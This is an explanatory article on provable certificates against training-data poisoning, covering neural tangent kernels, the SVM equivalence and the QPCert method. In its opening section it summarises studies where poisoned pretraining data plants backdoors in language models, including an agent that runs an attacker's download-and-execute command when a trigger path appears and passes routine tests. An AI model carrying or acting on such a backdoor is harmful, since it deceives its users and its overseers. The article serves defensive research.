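# Certifying neural networks against data poisoning with the neural tangent kernel

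## Poisoning, certificates and support vector machines

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine learning model's training data to change what the model later predicts. An attacker can do this without access to the model, by supplying some of the text, images or labels used to train it. Many people can do so, because developers gather much of their data from the public web or from users. A poisoning certificate is a proof that no change to the training data, within stated limits, would alter a given prediction. Such proofs are hard to obtain for neural networks because it is difficult to trace how a change in the data affects the trained network. Since 2024, researchers have avoided part of this difficulty by using the neural tangent kernel, a description of how very wide networks train, which lets them treat such a network as an older and simpler classifier, the support vector machine.

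The threat extends to current language models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, of which 0.1% came from a simulated attacker. The planted documents read like ordinary technical prose. They stated, for example in a note accompanying a code change, that file paths containing "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer's command line. On 92.7% of requests that mentioned such a path, the largest agent still produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. This measure favors the attacker, and the figure was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. But the poisoned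 models never produced the command on a test set of ordinary requests, and their scores on general benchmarks stayed within one point of those of clean models, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

Most defences are empirical. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that remove suspicious examples before training, limit their effect during training, or inspect the finished model. An attacker who knows the defence can often design around it. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for wanting proofs instead. Existing proofs for neural networks concern classifiers much smaller than the agents just described.

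### Attacks and budgets

Label flipping changes only the labels of training examples. For instance, a spammer might mark junk mail as innocuous and legitimate mail as spam in a spam filter's training data. A clean-label attack leaves the labels alone and changes the features, such as the pixels of an image, by a bounded amount. A backdoor attack poisons the training data and also alters the test input, usually by planting a trigger, as in the file paths above. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) uses "backdoor attack" more broadly, for any bounded change to training features combined with a bounded change to the features of the test input. An attacker who can insert whole new documents, as in the language-model experiment, has more power than one who can only alter existing examples in these ways.

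The budget limits how much the attacker may change. For label flipping, it is the number r of labels the attacker may flip among the m labelled training examples, or a fraction ε of them, rounded down. With 20 labels and ε = 0.05, the attacker may flip one label. For altered features, the budget limits both the fraction of examples the attacker controls and the distance δ by which each one's features may move.

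For large data sets, it matters whether the budget is stated as a fraction or as a number, because even a tiny fraction can include enough poisoned samples for an attack to succeed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

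### What a certificate proves

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, define robustness to poisoning in a way that fits all the later work. Let T be a training set, L a training algorithm, and Δ(T) the collection of all data sets that the attacker could have produced within the budget. The prediction for an input x is robust if training on any data set in Δ(T) gives x the same label as training on T, that is, if L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T).

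The definition does not require the label to be correct. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) considers this the suitable guarantee for decisions about individuals, such as loans or parole, because a certified prediction that is wrong would also have been wrong without the attacker.

Checking the definition by brute force is feasible only for very small data sets. If an attacker may have contributed up to two of 13 training examples, brute force requires retraining 92 times, once for each way of leaving out at most two. For up to ten of 1,000 examples, Drews and colleagues put the number of data sets at about 10²³. A certificate therefore has to cover all of them without checking each one.

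A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples closest to a test input and takes a majority vote among their labels. As a small example, suppose there are two classes, 11 neighbours vote, and the attacker can only flip labels. Each flip then moves at most one vote from the winning class to the other, which narrows the gap between them by at most two. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) bases its guarantees on this kind of count. The certified radius is the largest number of flips under which the prediction provably stays the same. The last column of the table gives the radius from a deliberately cruder proof, which assumes that the winning class loses two votes with every flip.

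| Test input | Votes for and against the predicted class | Prediction correct | Exact certified radius | Radius from the cruder proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 to 0 | yes | 5 | 2 |
| B | 9 to 2 | yes | 3 | 1 |
| C | 7 to 4 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| D | 6 to 5 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| E | 8 to 3 | no | 2 | 1 |

At a budget of two flips, the exact radii cover A, B and E. The certified ratio, the share of predictions proved stable whether right or wrong, is therefore 60%. Certified accuracy counts only those that are also correct, A and B, so it is 40%. With the cruder proof, both figures drop to 20%, although the classifier is no easier to attack.

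That difference separates an exact certificate from an incomplete one. When an exact certificate classifies a prediction as non-robust, a successful attack exists, as with the three flips that overturn E. An incomplete certificate is still sound, because every prediction it certifies is robust, but it may fail to certify a prediction only because the proof is loose. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters for research as well as for security. If an incomplete method certifies more predictions for one network design than for another, researchers cannot tell whether the design is more robust or just easier to analyse.

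Scoring test inputs one at a time is pessimistic, because the attacker must use the same poisoned data set for all of them. Jia and colleagues give an example with two test inputs, where an attacker allowed three changes to the training data can flip either prediction but not both. The certified accuracy is zero if the inputs are scored separately and one half if they are scored together.

### Training inside the attacker's problem

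To find the worst attack on a model, one has to choose the poisoned data while allowing for the fact that training will then choose the model. With D for the clean data, A(D) for the data sets within the budget and θ for the model's parameters, the problem reads:

minimise Lₐₜₜ(θ, D′)  subject to  D′ ∈ A(D)  and  θ ∈ arg min L(·, D′)

Here L is the ordinary training loss, and Lₐₜₜ measures how well the attack succeeds. This is a bilevel problem because its last condition is itself an optimisation problem. For a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of its output, Lₐₜₜ can be the output after poisoning multiplied by the sign of the output before poisoning. If the smallest value the attacker can reach is above zero, no attack changes the sign, and the solution is a certificate.

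An attack at test time targets a finished network with fixed weights, so a certificate only has to bound how far the output can move as the input varies within a small region. Computing this exactly is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. But the function is fully specified, and according to Sabanayagam and colleagues, exact methods for image classifiers reach CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Under poisoning, by contrast, the weights are unknowns that depend on the attack. Flipping one label changes a gradient, which changes the weights and therefore every later gradient. The training loss of a network also usually has more than one minimum, so the condition on θ does not determine a single model. Finally, the problem is bilevel, and Gosch and colleagues recall that such problems are NP-hard even if both levels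 are linear.

Before 2024, researchers avoided this problem rather than solving it for a neural network. Black-box certificates use only the outputs of models, and one family of them rests on randomised smoothing. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, imagine flipping each training label at random with probability q, training a classifier on the result, and letting all such classifiers vote. If the winning class has a share p of the vote, its victory survives any r adversarial flips with

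r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

With q = 0.3 and a vote share of 99%, the bound allows four flips; with q = 0.1 it allows none. More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy. Estimating p by sampling would take thousands of training runs, so the method uses a linear classifier, for which a formula can replace the sampling, on features from an existing network. On the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, it kept a certified accuracy of 75% with 4% of the labels flipped, while an undefended network did worse than chance at that level of poisoning. Other black-box certificates take a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. In both cases the guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single network trained normally. Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider such guarantees overly conservative because they ignore how the voting models work.

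White-box certificates use the internals of the model and its training, and until 2024 they existed only for models whose training is simple enough to trace. Drews and colleagues followed the construction of a decision tree for a whole collection of data sets at once, keeping ranges of possible counts where the ordinary algorithm keeps single numbers. For one handwritten seven, they proved in 90 seconds that up to 192 malicious training examples could not have changed the label, which covers about 10⁴³² possible data sets. The method is incomplete because the ranges can include counts that no data set in the collection would produce. Nearest-neighbour classifiers can be certified with the counting argument above. For naive Bayes classifiers, which combine simple frequency counts, *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm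 that decides whether a prediction stays the same however one fills in the missing entries of a data set. Gosch and colleagues, surveying the field in 2024, found no white-box certificate for any model beyond these three.

### The support vector machine

A support vector machine, or SVM, falls between those simple models and a neural network. It can draw complicated boundaries between classes, but its training problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. A feature map Φ sends each input to a point in a space that may have very many dimensions, where the SVM separates the two classes with a flat boundary. The output for an input x is the inner product f(x) = ⟨β, Φ(x)⟩, where the vector β is found in training, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The kernel Q(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ measures how similar two inputs are after the mapping. Training and prediction need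 only these similarities, so there is no need to compute Φ itself.

Labels y are +1 or −1. The hinge loss of a training example is max(0, 1 − y f(x)): zero if the example lies on the correct side with a margin of at least 1, and growing steadily as it falls short. Training minimises

½‖β‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The first term keeps β small and the second penalises errors. The regularisation constant C sets their relative weight. A small C means strong regularisation and gives any one example little influence. This is called the soft-margin SVM because it allows some violations of the margin.

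Textbook support vector machines add a constant b, the bias or offset, to the output. The certificates leave it out, following Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*. Little is lost, because giving every example an extra feature with the constant value 1 has much the same effect. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2011), in *Training SVMs Without Offset*, found that their training algorithm for the version without a bias needs significantly fewer iterations. Leaving out the bias also removes an equation that would tie the weights of all training examples together.

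Those weights appear when one rewrites the training problem in its dual form, an equivalent problem with one unknown αᵢ for each training example:

minimise −Σᵢ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ αᵢ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ  subject to  0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

The prediction for a test input t is then the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ. When the kernel values are positive, each training example pushes the prediction towards its own label, in proportion to its weight and its similarity to t. The dual problem may have several solutions, but they all give the same β and therefore the same prediction, so "the model trained on this data" is well defined. An attack can flip the labels yᵢ, which leaves the kernel unchanged, or alter the features, which changes the kernel.

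At the solution every training example is in one of three states, and the conditions for an optimum say which:

- αᵢ = 0: the example lies on the correct side with a margin of at least 1, and deleting it would leave the classifier unchanged.
- 0 < αᵢ < C: the example lies exactly on the margin, with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1.
- αᵢ = C: the example lies on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side altogether. Its pull has reached the limit, and it contributes at most C·|Qₜᵢ| to the output for t.

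An example with three training points on a line shows how poisoning can change these states. Suppose the kernel is the product xx′ and C = 1. The points x = 3 and x = 0.5 have the label +1, and x = −1 has the label −1. Training gives f(x) = x. The point at 3 is beyond the margin and has weight 0, the point at −1 is on the margin with weight 0.5, and the point at 0.5 is inside the margin with weight 1. If an attacker flips the label at 3, the weight there rises from 0 to about 0.61, the weight at −1 rises to the cap of 1, and the new classifier is f(x) = −x/3, which reverses every prediction. One therefore cannot infer the effect of an attack from the old weights. A certificate has to allow for every way the weights may settle after retraining, and with three states for each of 20 training examples, there are about 3.5 billion combinations to rule out or account for.

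This is relevant to neural networks only because Chen and colleagues showed that an infinitely wide network, trained with the hinge loss and the same kind of regularisation, makes the same predictions as an SVM whose kernel is the network's neural tangent kernel.

### Node classification

Much of the work on these certificates tests them on graphs. In node classification, the data form a single network of items, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each node has features, such as the words in a paper, but only m of the n nodes have labels, and the task is to infer the rest. A graph neural network (GNN) mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours before classifying it. An attacker who alters one node's features therefore also affects the nodes around it, so a certificate against such changes has to account for those effects.

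The setting is attractive because it has few labels. The dual problem has one weight per labelled example and none for unlabelled nodes, and the computation needed for certification grows steeply with the number of labelled examples, m. Sabanayagam and colleagues train on 20 labelled nodes per class for Citeseer and ten per class for most of their other data sets, so a task with two classes may involve just 20 labels. Using so few is normal practice for graphs, but it makes each label unusually important. On the Karate Club network, a small graph of friendships, the same researchers found that flipping one well-chosen label cuts the accuracy of a standard GNN by 50%. Robustness figures for models that depend on a handful of labels may be a poor guide to models trained on thousands.

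## How the neural tangent kernel describes training

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. For an ordinary network, the dependence of the final parameters on the training data is too complicated to write down, which is why the attacker's bilevel problem is hard. The neural tangent kernel describes training through changes in the network's outputs instead of its parameters. For very wide networks, the equation for the outputs becomes simple enough to solve.

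### From parameters to outputs

Let f(θ, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ for an input x. The gradient ∇f(θ, x) has one entry per parameter, which measures how fast the output changes as that parameter changes. While the parameters stay close to their starting values θ₀, a first-order expansion gives a good approximation:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ⟨∇f(θ₀, x), θ − θ₀⟩

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, call the right-hand side the linearised network. It is linear in the parameters but usually not in the input, so it can still draw curved boundaries between classes. Apart from the starting output, it has the same form as the SVM's output ⟨β, Φ(x)⟩. The feature map Φ(x) is the gradient at the start of training, and β is the total movement of the parameters, θ − θ₀. The kernel for this feature map is

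Q(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(θ₀, x), ∇f(θ₀, x′)⟩

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced and named this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Its value is large when changing the same parameters moves the outputs for x and x′ in the same direction.

The kernel matters because it governs how training on one input affects the output for another. Suppose the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, an idealisation called gradient flow. Let s stand for training time, and let ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. The parameters then move at the rate

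dθ/ds = −Σᵢ ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ∇f(θ, xᵢ)

By the chain rule, the output for any input x changes at a rate equal to the inner product of ∇f(θ, x) with dθ/ds:

df(x)/ds = −Σᵢ ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) Q(x, xᵢ)

For the squared loss ½(f − y)², the derivative ℓ′ is the error f − y. If the output for a training example is 1 below its label, and the kernel value between that example and x is 1.6, then a step of size 0.1 on that example raises the output for x by about 0.16.

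This equation is exact for a network of any width if we compute Q from the current parameters rather than the initial ones. In an ordinary network, Q changes during training in a way that depends on the data. An attacker who flips a label therefore also changes later values of Q, so the equation alone does not make the attack easier to analyse.

### Why the kernel stays fixed in very wide networks

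A network with one hidden layer of h neurons shows what changes with width. Its output is

f(x) = √(2/h) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(uⱼ·x)

where σ(a) = max(0, a) is the ReLU activation, uⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j and vⱼ is its outgoing weight. Every weight starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Placing the factor 1/√h in front of the sum, instead of making the starting weights smaller, is called the NTK parameterisation. It keeps the output at a moderate size however many neurons there are.

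At the start of training, the kernel is an average over h random neurons. By the law of large numbers, this average converges to a fixed value as h grows, so two wide networks with different random weights have nearly the same kernel. During training, the derivative of the output with respect to any single weight is of order 1/√h. Because the number of weights grows in proportion to h, moving each weight by order 1/√h can change the output by order 1. But a weight that starts near 1 and moves by 1/√h hardly alters how its neuron responds to any input. The kernel therefore hardly changes, even though the output changes a lot. Jacot and colleagues point out that the hidden layers still learn, because the neurons' changes add up even though each one vanishes as the width grows.

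Jacot and colleagues proved both parts of this argument for fully connected networks of any depth. Their proof covers a fixed length of training, assumes a smooth activation function and lets the layers become infinitely wide one after another. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) removed several of these restrictions for the squared loss. Its theorem applies to ReLU networks that are trained to convergence and whose layers all have the same finite width. It guarantees that the trained network's output is close to the kernel method's, with high probability over the random starting weights, once the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of training examples and some other quantities.

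According to *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020), the tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. The paper also shows that great width does not guarantee a constant kernel for every kind of network. Its positive results cover networks with a linear output layer, which the poisoning certificates also assume.

In experiments, the kernel changes less during training as networks get wider, as the theory predicts. Jacot and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of either 500 or 10,000 neurons for 200 steps. The kernel grew noticeably in the narrower networks and stayed almost fixed in the wider ones. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width, faster than the 1/√width that their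 theory guarantees. Some error remains at any finite width, so a statement about the kernel is exact only for the infinitely wide network.

### The kernel of a network with one hidden layer

For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network above, the kernel is the sum of two terms, one from the gradient with respect to the outgoing weights vⱼ and one from the gradient with respect to the incoming weights uⱼ. The first term is the average of 2σ(uⱼ·x)σ(uⱼ·x′) over all neurons. The second is x·x′ times the average of 2vⱼ² over all neurons, where neurons inactive for either input count as zero.

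Suppose both inputs have length 1 and the network has no biases. Then only the cosine z of the angle between the inputs matters, and as the width grows the two averages tend to limits that depend on these functions:

κ₀(z) = 1 − arccos(z)/π

κ₁(z) = zκ₀(z) + √(1 − z²)/π

Here κ₀ is twice the probability that a random neuron is active for both inputs. The kernel is

Q(z) = zκ₀(z) + κ₁(z)

This is the one-layer case of Arora and colleagues' general formula for deep networks. If training changed only the output layer, the kernel would be κ₁ alone.

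| Angle between inputs | Cosine z | Term from incoming weights, zκ₀(z) | Term from outgoing weights, κ₁(z) | Kernel Q(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.60 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 120° | −0.50 | −0.17 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| 150° | −0.87 | −0.14 | 0.01 | −0.13 |

Training on one input therefore strongly affects the network's output for inputs in similar directions and weakly affects it for perpendicular ones. When the angle between two inputs is between about 113 and 180 degrees, raising the output for one slightly lowers it for the other. At 180 degrees the kernel is zero, because without biases no neuron is active for both an input and its opposite.

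Each added layer changes the kernel by the same rule. With a second hidden layer, the kernel becomes Q(z)κ₀(κ₁(z)) + κ₁(κ₁(z)). Its value rises from 2 to 3 for identical inputs and from 0.32 to about 0.69 for perpendicular ones, so perpendicular inputs become more strongly linked, relative to identical ones, as the network gets deeper. Convolutional and graph neural networks have their own tangent kernels, and those of graph neural networks also depend on the links between nodes.

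The kernel's scale depends partly on convention. For inputs of length 1, Chen and colleagues' formula equals Q(z) divided by twice the number of input features, because they scale the weights differently. Multiplying a kernel by a constant has the same effect on an SVM's predictions as multiplying C by that constant, so values of C from different papers are comparable only if the kernels have the same scale.

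### Squared loss

With a fixed kernel and the squared loss, the equation for the outputs has an exact solution. Let Q now stand for the m × m matrix of kernel values between the training examples, qₜ for the list of m kernel values between a test input t and those examples, and y for the list of labels. If the network's output starts at zero and training runs to the end, the output for t is

f(t) = qₜᵀ Q⁻¹ y

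This is kernel regression, a method that statisticians used long before anyone connected it with neural networks. With regularisation, training instead minimises

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖β‖²

and the output becomes

f(t) = qₜᵀ (Q + λI)⁻¹ y

where I is the identity matrix. A larger λ means stronger regularisation, whereas in an SVM it is a smaller C that does this.

The formula is easier to interpret as a weighted sum of the training labels, f(t) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are the entries of (Q + λI)⁻¹qₜ. The vector qₜ contains each training example's similarity to the test input, and the inverse matrix corrects for similarity among the training examples, so that two near-copies share the influence that one would have had alone. Because the weights don't depend on the labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues can certify regression by replacing the kernel values between the test input and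 the training examples with these weights and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged.

As an example, take two perpendicular training points, the first with the label +1 and the second with the label −1. The test point lies between them, 30 degrees from the first and 60 degrees from the second. According to the table, the kernel matrix has 2 on its diagonal and 0.32 elsewhere, and qₜ = (1.60, 0.94). With λ = 0, the weights are about 0.745 for the first point and 0.353 for the second, so the output is

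0.745 × (+1) + 0.353 × (−1) ≈ 0.39

and the network predicts the positive class. If an attacker flips the first label, the weights stay the same and the output becomes −0.745 − 0.353 ≈ −1.10, which reverses the prediction. Flipping only the second label instead would raise the output to 1.10. In general, flipping label i changes the output by −2wᵢyᵢ, and the effects of several flips simply add up.

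Regularisation shrinks both the effect of flipping a label and the output that the attacker has to reverse. With λ = 1, the weights in the example fall to about 0.51 and 0.26. Flipping the first label now moves the output by 1.01 instead of 1.49, but the output starts at only 0.25, so the prediction still changes. Whether more regularisation makes a prediction safer therefore depends on how it changes the relative sizes of the weights.

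The solution also covers training that stops early. In the example with λ = 0, the output for the test point at training time s is 0.39 × (1 − e^(−1.68s)), so at s = 1 it is 0.32. The rate 1.68 is an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If the two labels were equal, the rate would be the other eigenvalue, 2.32. Jacot and colleagues note that training fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first and that those with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, which they see as a reason to stop training early.

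The assumption that the output starts at zero matters when there is no regularisation. A randomly initialised network starts with a random output, which unregularised training corrects at the training points but only partly elsewhere, so two infinitely wide networks trained on the same data can give different outputs for the same test input. To remove this difference, Arora and colleagues multiply the network's output by a small constant, while Chen and colleagues subtract the starting output in their experiments. With regularisation (λ > 0), the influence of the starting output fades in proportion to e^(−λs).

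### Hinge loss and the support vector machine

Until 2021, the main results on wide networks covered the squared loss and mostly left out regularisation. Chen and colleagues extended them to a family of regularised losses, including the hinge loss that SVMs use. They train a network on the SVM's objective with ½‖W‖² in place of ½‖β‖², where W contains only the last layer's weights. The hinge loss has no derivative at its kink, so they use subgradient descent, which picks one of the possible slopes there.

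Penalising just the last layer keeps the equation for the outputs simple. The network's output is linear in W, and the penalty pulls W towards zero at a rate equal to W itself. It therefore pulls the output f(x) towards zero at the rate f(x). Adding the effect of the hinge loss gives

df(x)/ds = −f(x) + C Σᵢ yᵢ Q(x, xᵢ)

where the sum includes only the examples that fall short of the margin, those with yᵢf(xᵢ) < 1. An SVM with kernel Q follows exactly the same equation when subgradient descent trains it. If both start from the same outputs and the kernel stays fixed, they remain equal throughout training and end with the same predictions.

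The equation also accounts for SVM weights between 0 and C. An example that settles exactly on the margin keeps crossing it during training, so its contribution switches on and off, and αᵢ is the average strength of that contribution.

The theorem requires the network to have a linear output layer, use the NTK parameterisation and start with the same outputs as the SVM, which one can arrange by setting both to zero. The network's layers must also be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU, although Chen and colleagues use ReLU layers in their experiments and their kernel formula. This may be only a technical gap, since the theorem of Arora and colleagues covers ReLU for the squared loss, and Jacot and colleagues suspect that their own smoothness assumptions are unnecessary.

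The proof that the kernel stays constant also assumes, without proving it, that the parameters remain within a fixed distance of their starting values. It is not obvious that they do with this loss, because the penalty pulls the last layer towards zero rather than towards its starting values. Penalising the distance of all parameters from their starting values would avoid the problem. For a linearised network whose output starts at zero, this penalty gives the SVM's training problem directly.

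Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 128 images of handwritten zeros and ones. The outputs of a three-layer ReLU network with 10,000 neurons per layer closely followed those of the SVM during training. A network with 900 neurons per layer matched the SVM less closely. The task is easy (they report accuracies above 99.7% for every kernel model they tried), so this is a limited test of the equivalence.

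For certification, the equivalence replaces the network's non-convex training problem with the SVM's convex one. It also removes width as an obstacle, as Chen and colleagues showed with certificates against changes to a test image. Interval bound propagation, a standard method for finite networks, passes ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer, and these ranges become looser as the layers get wider. For networks with one hidden layer, the average change per pixel that it could certify fell from 0.0073 at a width of 1,000 to 0.0003 at a width of one million. For the equivalent SVM, bounds on the kernel values certified an average change of 0.0080.

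In these tests, increasing the regularisation parameter λ for kernel regression from almost zero to 1,000 also increased the certified change by a factor of several hundred, while accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. These certificates are incomplete, so part of the increase could come from tighter proofs rather than greater robustness.

### Where an attack enters

Flipping labels doesn't change the kernel values, because they depend only on the inputs and the architecture. For regression, the weights wᵢ also stay the same, so the attacker only chooses which signs to reverse in a sum of known terms. An SVM is harder to handle because its weights αᵢ depend on the labels. In the example with two training points and C = 1, flipping the first label lowers both weights αᵢ from about 0.59 to 0.43. The SVM still gives the same outputs as regression without regularisation, 0.39 before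 the flip and −1.10 after it, because both points lie exactly on the margin each time.

A clean-label attack changes the kernel instead. A set of 20 training examples has 210 distinct kernel values, and altering the features of one example can change 20 of these, along with its kernel value with the test input. On a graph, the kernel values of neighbouring nodes can change too. In the two-point example, suppose the attacker turns the first training point 10 degrees further away from both the second training point and the test point, which moves it about 0.17. Its kernel value with the test point falls from 1.60 to 1.40, and its kernel value with the second training point falls from 0.32 to 0.16. The regression weights change to about 0.66 and 0.42, and the output drops from 0.39 to 0.25.

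The altered features affect training only through these kernel values, as Gosch and colleagues point out for the SVM. We can therefore compute a certificate by treating the kernel values as the unknowns, as long as we have bounds on how much the attacker can change them. A backdoor attack that also alters the test input changes every kernel value in qₜ, including those for training examples the attacker didn't alter.

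## QPCert: bounding the effect of altered features

QPCert, the certificate from Gosch and colleagues, treats an attack on the features as a change to the table of kernel values, each of which can vary only within known bounds. It searches all such tables for one that reverses the prediction. If there is none, the prediction is robust. The method works for an SVM with any kernel whose values one can bound, and therefore for an infinitely wide network through its NTK. It is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to certify a prediction that is in fact robust, whereas an exact answer is possible for flipped labels. Gosch and colleagues describe it as the first white-box poisoning certificate for neural networks, although *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), which bounds the training of ordinary finite networks, also presents its method as a first.

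### What the attacker may change

QPCert assumes that someone has checked part of the data. The verified nodes are known to be clean, and the attacker may alter the features of any of the others. An altered node's feature vector x can move to any x̃ with

‖x̃ − x‖ₚ ≤ δ

The choice of p sets the shape of the region. With p = ∞, each feature may change by up to δ. With p = 2, δ limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered features, and with p = 1 it limits the sum of the sizes of the changes. The attacker can't change the labels or the links between nodes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also change the test node's features, within the same limit.

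The threat model gives the attacker a fraction ε of the nodes, but the calculation lets all unverified nodes change at once. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result too pessimistic when most of the data is unverified and the attacker controls only a few nodes. The limit δ, however, makes it possible to certify against an attacker who alters every training example. Most poisoning certificates let the attacker replace an example with anything, so they cannot certify any prediction when the attacker controls the whole training set.

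### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

Let ŷ be the class, +1 or −1, that the SVM predicts for the test node t after training on clean data. The attacker wants to make

ŷ Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Q̃ₜᵢ

as small as possible, where Q̃ is a kernel matrix the attacker can produce and the weights α solve the SVM's training problem for that matrix. QPCert replaces this second requirement with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that describe an optimum. For each training example i, they are

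Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ αⱼ Q̃ᵢⱼ = 1 + uᵢ − vᵢ

uᵢ αᵢ = 0 and vᵢ (C − αᵢ) = 0

with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and with uᵢ and vᵢ at least zero. The left side of the first equation is yᵢf(xᵢ), so uᵢ is the amount by which the example exceeds the margin of 1 and vᵢ is the amount by which it falls short. The two products then restate the three possible states of a training example.

For most models, this replacement would be inexact. A network's training loss has saddle points and poor local minima that satisfy the same kind of conditions, so the attacker's problem would include models that training never produces. The SVM's dual problem is convex, so any weights that satisfy the KKT conditions are a global optimum. Every global optimum also satisfies the conditions, and the new problem keeps the same global solutions, if there are weights strictly inside their limits for every kernel matrix the attacker could produce. There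 always are, because αᵢ = C/2 is strictly inside the limits whatever the kernel is.

Gosch and colleagues point out that Mei and Zhu had already collapsed the two levels into one for SVMs in 2015, in order to generate attacks, but solved the resulting problem only heuristically. A heuristic solution is good enough for an attacker, who needs one poisoned data set that works, but a certificate needs a lower limit on everything the attacker could achieve.

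The two-point example from the previous section, with C = 1, illustrates the whole derivation. Both training points are on the margin, so the first KKT condition reads

2α₁ − 0.32α₂ = 1 and 2α₂ − 0.32α₁ = 1

As before, both weights are about 0.59 and the output is 1.60α₁ − 0.94α₂ ≈ 0.39. If the attacker can turn the first training point by up to 10 degrees either way in the plane of the three points, its kernel value with the test point can be anywhere from 1.40 to 1.78, and with the second training point anywhere from 0.16 to 0.51. The attacker's best choice is the turn from the previous section, which lowers the output to 0.25. The output stays positive, so the prediction is robust, but the certificate may not be able to prove it.

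### Switches and big-M constants

Two kinds of products still stand in the way of a linear problem. The first kind, uᵢαᵢ = 0 and vᵢ(C − αᵢ) = 0, only says that one of two quantities must be zero, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 can express that. QPCert introduces two such switches, sᵢ and tᵢ, for each training example:

uᵢ ≤ Mᵤ sᵢ and αᵢ ≤ C(1 − sᵢ)

vᵢ ≤ Mᵥ tᵢ and C − αᵢ ≤ C(1 − tᵢ)

If sᵢ = 1, the weight must be 0 and uᵢ may be positive. If tᵢ = 1, the weight must be C and vᵢ may be positive. If both switches are 0, the example lies on the margin. They cannot both be 1, since the weight would have to be 0 and C at once.

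The big-M constants Mᵤ and Mᵥ are there only to leave uᵢ and vᵢ free when their switch is on. If they are too small, they exclude legitimate solutions. Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A leader chooses x between 0 and 2 to maximise x + y, and a follower then picks the smallest y ≥ 0 for which x − 0.01y ≤ 1. The best choice is x = 2, which forces y = 100, for a total of 102. With the constants for the follower's multipliers set to 50, the reformulated problem gives a total of only 1. The usual check is to see whether the solution reaches one of the constants and, if so, to raise that constant. Here the solution reaches none of them, so the check misses the error.

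In the power-market models Pineda and Morales had in mind, such an error leads to a bad investment plan. It would be worse in a certificate, because the forbidden solution might be the attacker's best attack, and the method would then certify a prediction that an attacker can reverse.

Checking a given pair of constants is hard in general. Kleinert and colleagues proved in 2020 that it is co-NP-complete for problems that are linear at both levels, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, showed that one can still compute correct constants in polynomial time, which Kleinert and colleagues had concluded was hopeless. But these constants may be far larger than necessary, and his formula contains factorials. Huge constants give the solver weak bounds and magnify small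 rounding errors in the switches.

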